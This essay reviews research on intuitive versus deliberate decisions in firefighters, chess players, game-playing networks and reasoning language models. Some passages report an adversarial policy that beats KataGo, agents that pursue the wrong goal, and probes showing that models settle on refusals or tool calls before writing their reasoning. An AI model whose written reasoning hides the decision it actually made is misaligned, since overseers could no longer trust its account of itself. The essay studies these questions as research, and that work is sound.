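|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
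| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Officers compared options at about 12% of the decision points, and most decisions took less than a minute. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), written with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein recalls that he had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, but they usually considered only one.

Klein and colleagues described what the officers did instead as recognition-primed decision making:

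1. The commander takes in cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises the fire as a familiar type.
2. The familiar type brings to mind goals, expectations about what will happen next and a usual response.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response in this particular place.
4. If it works in imagination, the commander gives the order. If it doesn't, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next most usual response.
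5. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of a standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and ordered one, all in less than a minute. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

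He considered each option's drawbacks but never compared the options with one another. He imagined the consequences of one option at a time and took the first that seemed good enough, which is closer to planning than to Franklin's method of listing pros and cons in columns.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The officers rarely thought of themselves as choosing, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives or ask what a foolish novice might have done. Counting these cases as decisions raises the share made without comparison, because an officer can't have compared options that never occurred to him. Klein and colleagues call this part of the analysis largely inferential, and they did not formally check whether two coders would agree.

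The officers might also have forgotten brief comparisons between options, since eleven of the incidents had happened more than three years before the interview. But the interviewers first pressed for signs of deliberation, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these officers seldom weighed options explicitly. It can't show whether they weighed cues implicitly when they recognised what kind of fire they were facing.

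### When to trust a first idea

A commander can safely skip comparing options only if the first one that comes to mind is usually good. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the most critical part of the model is the claim that experience produces such options.

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistaken intuitions, and he and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust intuition. They ended up agreeing on two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will work, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced nurses, for example, can spot a dangerous infection in a newborn before blood tests show it. Traders can't learn to predict a share price this way, because the price already reflects any reliable public cue.

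Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

Someone judging an intuition should look at how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the person had to learn it, rather than at how confident the person feels. Correct and incorrect intuitions come to mind in the same way, and Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

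An explicit weighted sum can do better than the expert it imitates when the cues are weak. Lewis Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated the weights behind each clinician's judgements and used them to judge new cases. These formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the clinicians' inconsistency, since a clinician might judge the same scores differently on another day. A weighted sum can therefore fit a clinician's judgements well enough to be useful, even though the clinician doesn't apply it reliably.

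### Fast and slow chess

Chess allows a closer comparison of hurried and unhurried decisions than firefighting, where the same fire can't be fought twice. The same people play chess at different speeds, and observers can assess every move.

Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared three chess masters with three weaker club players in slow games, with 90 minutes for 40 moves, and in much faster "blitz" games. Expert ratings of the moves fell under time pressure for the weaker players but hardly at all for the masters, which suggested that masters depend mostly on recognising patterns. But as *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* points out, the ratings of moves in the slow games didn't distinguish the masters from the club players, whom they should have beaten almost every time. Ratings that missed so large a difference in skill could easily have missed the effect of time pressure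 on the masters.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer instead. They analysed hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters, according to the abstract in Chabris's *Selected Publications*. Gobet reports the detailed figures in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. A blunder was generally a move that the program rated at least one and a half pawns worse than the best one available.

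| Kind of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without sight of the board | About the same | 7.63 |

Players made 36.5% more blunders in rapid chess than in classical chess, with less than a sixth of the time. Chabris and Hearst called this increase substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters as well as recognition. Gobet draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He argues that if skill depended mainly on search, cutting the search so drastically should have increased blunders more.

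At 40 moves a game, the difference is between one blunder every five games and one about every three and a half. Whether that is large depends on how much worse a theory of search predicts play should get, and Gobet concedes that nobody had a precise prediction. His argument also assumes that losing five-sixths of the search should make play much worse, but players might find most of the dangers in the first 30 seconds and spend the rest of the three minutes checking. Counting blunders also misses the small mistakes that probably decide many games between top players.

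Other evidence for recognition comes from Garry Kasparov's matches against several strong players at once. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly below his usual level, although he had little time for each board. His rating was about 100 points lower. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubt that the drop was slight, since it would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth.

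If strong players rely more than weak ones on fast recognition, hurrying everyone should hurt the weaker player more, and ratings should predict the winner at least as well as in slower games. In games on an online server and in world championship matches, ratings predicted results less well as the time limits got shorter. This suggests that strong players lose much of their advantage when they can't think ahead. Hurried games might also be less predictable for other reasons, such as players running out of time in winning positions.

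Success in blitz is still closely related to success in slow chess. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that rankings in blitz tournaments accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in players' rankings by their standard ratings. This is weaker evidence for recognition if players can still calculate in blitz, as *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues. Players who calculate well when they have three minutes for a move may also calculate well when they have five seconds.

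Moves that professionals play quickly tend to be better than ones they think about for longer. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* finds this even after allowing for how much time the player has left, how complex the position is and how clearly the best move stands out. Players probably move at once when a good move comes to mind and stop to think when none does, as the commanders did at the pumping station, so the finding doesn't show that thinking makes moves worse.

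### Answering twice

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys ask each person to answer twice, because comparing one person's hurried answer with another's considered one can't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind. People give the first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses on a grid, which takes up the attention that deliberation needs. They can then forget the pattern and think for as long as they like before answering again.

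In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of the tempting answer, 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at top American universities and up to 90% at less selective ones get it wrong.

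In seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem published in 2019, Bago and De Neys found that many people whose final answer was right had already been right the first time. Deliberation confirmed their answer, whereas the usual view is that such people first think of the wrong answer, 10 cents, and then correct themselves. Most people were wrong both times, so an extra chance to think often didn't help.

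Moral dilemmas are closer to weighing because there are considerations on each side. In another set of 2019 studies, Bago and De Neys asked people whether it was acceptable to sacrifice a few people to save more. Among those who accepted the sacrifice after reflection, over 70% had already accepted it under time pressure and cognitive load. Bago and De Neys suggest that people have competing intuitions about such cases, and that the stronger one determines their answer.

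A time limit of a few seconds and a memory task reduce deliberation but may not eliminate it. A correct first answer to the bat-and-ball problem may also reflect years of practice with similar sums. These experiments show fairly well that people often give the same answer after deliberating as they did when hurried, so the reasons they go through in between may not have produced the final answer.

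### Cooperation under time pressure

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) used time pressure to study a conflict between self-interest and generosity. Four players each decided how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each dollar produced two dollars for the group but returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it.

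Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than players who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues proposed that people learn to cooperate in daily life, where it usually benefits them, and bring the habit into the laboratory. On this account, deliberation lets them notice that they can earn more in this game by keeping the money.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories. Across all players, those who were hurried gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who waited, which is practically no difference. When the researchers excluded players who had broken the time limits, as the original study had, the hurried players gave 10.4 points more.

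The second result can appear even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%. Almost everyone told to wait can do so, so that group gives 60% on average. In the group given a deadline, only the quick people meet it, and they give 70%. Excluding the slow people from that group produces a difference of ten percentage points between groups that were identical to begin with.

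In the replication, 66% of the players under time pressure missed the ten-second deadline, so the replication undermines the original evidence more than it refutes the idea.

### Distraction and complex choices

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that unconscious thought handles complex choices better than conscious thought, which can consider only a few things at a time. They described four imaginary cars to participants, and one car had more good features than the others. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes while others solved anagrams. When each car had twelve features, those who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often.

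If he was right, people would do better without Franklin's sheet of paper on the choices that seem to need it. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the effect with 399 participants, under the conditions that earlier research suggested would favour it most, and found no advantage for distraction. They also pooled the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from small studies. There is no good evidence that distraction improves choices. These findings don't prove that the four minutes of conscious thought helped either, since people may have made up their minds while reading about the cars.

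### A network trained to imitate its own search

With a game-playing network, researchers can do what they can't do with people and remove one kind of deliberation completely. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned to play Go without studying human games. Like AlphaZero's, its network gives each move a probability p and produces an estimate v of who will win. Training repeated the following steps:

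1. The search program explored possible continuations about 1,600 times before each move. It started with moves that the network thought likely, and returned more often to those that led to good positions.
2. It turned the number of visits N(a) that each move received into a probability π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ), where τ sets how strongly the most visited move dominates.
3. It chose a move using π and continued until the game ended with a result z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
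4. The training program adjusted the network to make p closer to π and v closer to z, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large network weights.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. With τ = 1, π is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The search rates the second move higher than the network did, and training moves the network's probabilities towards π, so the network learns to imitate the results of its own search. The next search starts from a better guess and can find something the last one missed.

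The finished program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Ratings in Go and chess predict results by a formula, in which a player rated D points below an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to check by playing, but search clearly added a great deal. The network alone was still strong, with a rating close to that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion, Fan Hui.

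### Chess without search

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a single network to match a search program's evaluations of chess moves as closely as they could. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on about 15 billion of these estimates. The network estimated the value of every legal move, and a line of code picked the move with the highest value.

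The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it did much better than AlphaZero's move-choosing network without search, but worse than AlphaZero with search:

| Player | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network alone | 1,620 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero with 400 search steps per move | 2,502 |
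| Stockfish, with 0.05 seconds per position | 2,706 |

The rating against people came from a different pool of opponents, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable. People also tend to resign when they are losing badly, which spared the network from having to checkmate them. When many moves were winning, it sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions, so the play wasn't entirely free of search.

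Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported later in 2024 that a transformer with a better way of representing the board could match this strength with about a thirtieth of the computation. These results show that a network can play excellent chess without a search program, but they leave open whether it looks ahead within a single pass.

### Stored deliberation and its limits

A chess master's recognition and a guess from AlphaGo Zero's network may develop in similar ways. A line quoted in Math with Bad Drawings' *the mental machinery of the chess master* (2013) describes practice as turning slow, conscious reasoning into fast, unconscious perception. AlphaGo Zero's training did something comparable that anyone can inspect. Each search compared moves, and the network learned the result. A fast response can therefore draw on the stored results of earlier deliberation, as the commuter's habitual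 turn may.

Training can replace some kinds of deliberation more easily than others. Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta (2024) had a language model answer questions by slow methods that involved writing intermediate text, then trained it to give the same answers immediately. This worked for several methods, such as rephrasing a question before answering it, but not for step-by-step reasoning about arithmetic problems, perhaps because each new problem needs its own calculation.

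A stored response is also less reliable in situations unlike those that produced it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat protection. Good experts can sometimes tell that a case is unfamiliar and start to deliberate, as a fire officer did when his hose had too little effect and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out. The real fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute.

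Go programs can fail to detect such a mismatch. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The opponent didn't play Go well in general, but it won more than 97% of its games by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to defend. KataGo was using enough search to beat the best humans, but the search relied on the network to evaluate positions, so it didn't correct the network's mistake in time. Human players learned to use the same strategy.

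A fast response may also have no deliberation behind it. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned from reward alone, and no search program compared going right with going to the coin during their training. The agents' good results during training, like the typhoid doctor's excellent results, don't show that anyone or anything considered the alternatives.

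## Plans and competing goals inside game-playing networks

DeepMind's search-free chess network may look ahead within a single pass, or it may have learned a huge number of rules of thumb. Researchers can't tell which from its moves, because enough rules could produce the same ones. They also can't tell by checking whether a network plays better with more computing time, because it might use that time to search further or to apply its rules to the whole board over several steps. They therefore have to look at the network's internal activity.

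### How probes and interventions work

As a network runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A linear probe tries to read one fact from that list. For each possible answer k, it computes a score

lₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ gⱼ

Here gⱼ is the j-th number in the activity, and wₖⱼ is a weight that the researchers fit to examples with known answers. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. It can only multiply and add, so if it succeeds on new examples, the network probably already represents the fact in a form that needs little further computation.

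The network may still not use that fact. A probe that seems to read "will turn left" could be reading "the exit is on the left", which usually goes with it. To check, researchers change the activity during a run and watch what the network does. They can steer it towards answer k by adding that answer's weights to the activity:

g′ = g + wₖ

Any large change may disturb a network, so they also try random changes of about the same size.

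### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent's design comes from Arthur Guez and colleagues (2019). The agent has no built-in model of how pushes change the board and no search program, and it learned from reward over 250 million steps of play. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, so its memory has the same layout as the puzzle. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times. Each pass is called an internal tick, and the memory carries over from one tick to the next. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

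Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could find them only by letting it finish the puzzle.

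Some probes saw the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square, and others saw the numbers for the surrounding 3 × 3 patch. Comparison probes saw the same squares on the raw board. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which for a single answer such as "left" is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

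P is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and R is the share of the true "left" squares that it finds. Averaging the published scores over the five answers gives these figures for the third layer:

| What the probe predicts | One square, network | One square, raw board | 3 × 3 patch, network | 3 × 3 patch, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
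| Next push of a box off the square | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

One square of the raw board shows only what is on it, such as a wall or a box, so that comparison was easy to beat. But the network's numbers for the same square predict events that depend on the rest of the board, so the network must have combined that information at that square. Other probes predicted the agent's moves up to ten steps later only slightly better from the network's activity than from the raw board. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares on the board rather than as a timed sequence of moves.

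### How the plans change

The arrows across the board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues watched them change from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows first marked the shortest route from a box to a target, which ran down a corridor. A box in that corridor would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

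In another level, the arrows for two boxes led to the same target for the first three ticks. One box could reach only that target, and over the next two ticks the arrows for the other box moved to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the arrows sometimes did not change.

These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions. The researchers built the levels to make the plans easy to see, and they didn't count how often the agent corrects a bad plan. The arrows might also change because another rule of thumb takes effect, without the agent predicting what would go wrong.

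The evidence that plans guide action is much stronger. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

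| Layer changed | Walking route, probe weights | Walking route, random | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely between sets of random numbers. Changes based on the probe's weights worked much better on average. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also followed the long route through squares the researchers hadn't altered, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan.

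### What the agent does with extra time

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks. During those ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

Researchers designed 200 levels in which extra time should matter. In each, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, and the vast majority with it. To solve at least half of the levels in a related set, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long and three when it was 14.

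A search that spreads back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time would produce this pattern. The arrows did spread this way, and the agent's first move changed when they reached the entrance. Steering could also replace the extra time. When the researchers added an arrow leading into the corridor, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed.

Extra processing time matters less on ordinary puzzles. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the solve rate improves by 4.7% when a network of this design processes the first board ten times.

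### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues examined a separately trained network of the same design. It has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel and found 59 that carry planned paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times.

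Erasing the information these 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds a path as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, copy each mark to the next square. Paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and turn mainly when they can't continue straight.
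3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path. The same kernels carry these numbers back along the path and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The third step is a mechanism for the evaluation that Bush and colleagues' examples only suggested. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it by making the negative numbers at one wall positive. The network then kept a path that ran through the wall.

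The comparison in the fourth step is fairly crude. Every move slightly reduced the network's reward during training, but its path channels don't record how long a path is. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first. When the researchers gave it two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. This resembles a fire officer taking the first workable option more than Franklin balancing his columns. The network deliberates in the broad sense, since it compares routes before it acts, but it pursues a single goal and has little to weigh.

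The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 stopped the paths from fading. The network could then solve zigzag levels as large as 25 × 25 squares, up from 15 × 15, and a 40 × 40 version of another level that it had failed before. With a factor of 1.4, a path on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop.

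Their results also show that a probe can pick up things that accompany a plan without being part of it. Earlier probes had given weight to channels that matched the agent's movements but didn't control them. Using such a probe to steer the agent's own movements changed its next action as intended 21% of the time, while changing the path channels directly worked 53% of the time. For box movements, the figures were 83% and 86%.

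Taufeeque and colleagues found the same structures in four more networks of this design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and in an agent of the original design playing a small version of Pac-Man. But Sokoban suits these networks unusually well, because their memory is laid out like the board and a path extends from one square to the next. A language model has no board-like memory for researchers to examine, so evidence that it plans has to come from other tests. Even in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

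### Look-ahead that loses in chess

In chess, an attack may require a player to give up a piece or expose her own king, so planning and weighing are harder to separate. Leela Chess Zero is a program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. Its network has 15 layers and can choose a move in one pass, without search.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues presented evidence that this network looks ahead. They used puzzles that it solved correctly, each with one best line that seemed hard to find without considering later moves. They altered the position slightly and copied the resulting activity, one square at a time, into a run on the original position. Copying the activity at the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of current move. They also found a link that carries information from that square back to the square where the current move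 lands, and cutting it made the correct move less likely. Using probes, they could also predict the following move from the network's activity.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested whether this look-ahead determines the network's move. They found which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles that met similar conditions, the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different one in its final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles", and 45.6% of them end in checkmate with correct play.

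The look-ahead mechanism still seemed to work in these puzzles. Probes read the following move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, cutting the link that Jenner and colleagues had found reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

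Look-ahead may not be the only reason that earlier layers preferred the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues examined the forgotten puzzles in which they had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the link displaced that move from first place in only 29.9% of these puzzles. Other links or simple pattern recognition must have supported it in the rest.

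### Caution in the last layers

Most forgotten puzzles (87.3%) require a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move in its place. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used a chess program's scores for features such as king safety. If πₗ(m) is the probability that layer l gives move m, and Δcₘ is how much the move changes feature c, the layer's preference for that feature is

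Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) Δcₘ

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. Swapping the probabilities changes it to +2. In the real network, later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

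The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Steering in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that caution overrode look-ahead in each recovered puzzle, because with the same steering the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making the network more aggressive may help simply because the answers to these puzzles are often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified exactly how the network produces this caution, and they tested its causes in only one network.

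The researchers ruled out one explanation, that training had taught the network to prefer the wrong move in these positions. Leela's network learns to imitate its own search, as AlphaGo Zero's does. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The positions probably never came up in training, so a preference that works in ordinary games may have carried over to unusual ones.

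The last layer is useful overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version without the last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268. The layer discards some correct answers, but this may be a side effect of usually improving the move.

A network can therefore contain a deliberation-like process and still not act on its result, much as someone can judge that she should go back to work but keep reading her novel. Finding such a process isn't enough to predict what the network will do. But "override" may not be the best description of what happens in Leela. Look-ahead and caution could both be considerations that the network combines, with caution usually counting for more. To show this, researchers would need to vary the strength of each and find a steady trade-off between them.

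### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

A maze-solving network gives a simpler case of competing influences. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese that was always near the top right corner. Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

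At the point in each maze where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was closer. Straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for route length, which is odd if the network is only comparing routes, since nearby cheese may be behind a wall.

They could also change the two influences separately. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and recorded the difference in activity. Subtracting that difference in later runs made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. A similar method strengthened the pull of the corner. They also found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. Altering these channels could draw the mouse towards other squares, though not reliably.

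The network may weigh considerations without planning, since two influences affect one choice and changing either can change the result. But it might instead switch between goals without balancing them. It may also plan, because it must compute something about routes to find its way through unfamiliar mazes, and the study didn't test for Bush and colleagues' three conditions.

### Shard theory

Turner had already proposed a general account that would fit such a network. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), he and Quintin Pope argued that people's values consist of many "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. A baby who gets juice after reaching for it becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. As she learns more about the world, the same influence can favour plans that lead to juice, such as going to the kitchen. Her choice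 depends on which shards are active and how strongly each favours an action or plan.

If shard theory is right, seeing the juice can increase the weight given to juice, unlike in a weighted sum with fixed weights. The theory also implies that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it value reward, because training strengthens whatever influences led to the rewarded actions.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory overstates the role of learning, because studies of twins suggest that people partly inherit their values. A defender could reply that genes affect what people find rewarding, and so which shards they develop. Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022) criticises the theory's lack of precision. This is a more serious problem for anyone trying to test the theory, because with no limit on the number of shards or the contexts that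 activate them, it can fit almost any behaviour, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners can.

The maze results agree with shard theory, but an agent that gives each goal a fixed weight could also value both cheese and corners. The effect of straight-line distance is more informative because it suggests that cheese counts for more when it appears close. But an agent with fixed weights could show the same effect if it misjudged the length of the walk. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using pairs of mazes with equally long walks to cheese at different straight-line distances, and checking whether the network represents the walks as equally long. If it does and the mouse still prefers the cheese that appears closer, the weight on cheese must depend on context.

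## Whether reasoning language models decide before they write their reasons

A reasoning model's chain of thought can read like Franklin's columns of pros and cons, and the model can use what it has already written as it continues. But the model runs a forward pass before it writes the first word, and that pass might already settle the answer, in which case the text would only justify a choice the model had already made.

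Researchers test this mainly by looking for signs of a decision before the model finishes reasoning. One method is to train probes on the model's internal activity before it has written any reasoning, and see whether the probes can predict what it will do. Another is to cut the reasoning off partway, make the model answer immediately, and check whether more reasoning would have changed the answer.

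### Plans that never appear in the text

Language models can choose a word before they reach it, without writing anything about the choice. Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its internal activity already represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit".

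Not every model plans ahead in this way. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a model as planning for a later word only if some feature of its activity meets two conditions. The feature must promote that word while the model is still producing an earlier one. Suppressing the feature must also change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the output. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised.

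Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 programming problems that Gemma had solved. They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest as either. In one problem, an earlier version of the model promoted one symbol from the correct formula and one from a wrong formula. It gave the wrong formula, but gave the correct one when the researchers suppressed the wrong symbol.

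This is planning in a weaker sense than Bush and colleagues required of their Sokoban agent, since the model doesn't have to evaluate a plan's consequences. But it shows that a model's words can depend on a choice that doesn't appear in the text.

### Predicting a choice before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. They used probes to read the models' activity just before the first word of reasoning.

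A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that led to a tool call than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. Prediction became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and was almost perfect by the end. The early and late probes agreed more than 80% of the time.

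Refusals are also predictable early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four reasoning models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. Probes of the models' activity at the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. Probes given only that word did little better than guessing. Here too, the difference between eventual refusals and eventual compliance shrank once reasoning began and grew again near the end.

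In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a decision that probes could detect only much later. In their task, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. They compared their probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation.

| What the prediction is based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.63 |
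| Activity before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| Activity 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activity at the end of the reasoning | 0.98 |

During the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the model's activity predicted its decision hardly any better than the conversation alone did. Another probe was used to identify what kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. It was right about 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% at the end, compared with 20% for guessing. So the model seems to recognise the kind of situation immediately and decide what to do about it later.

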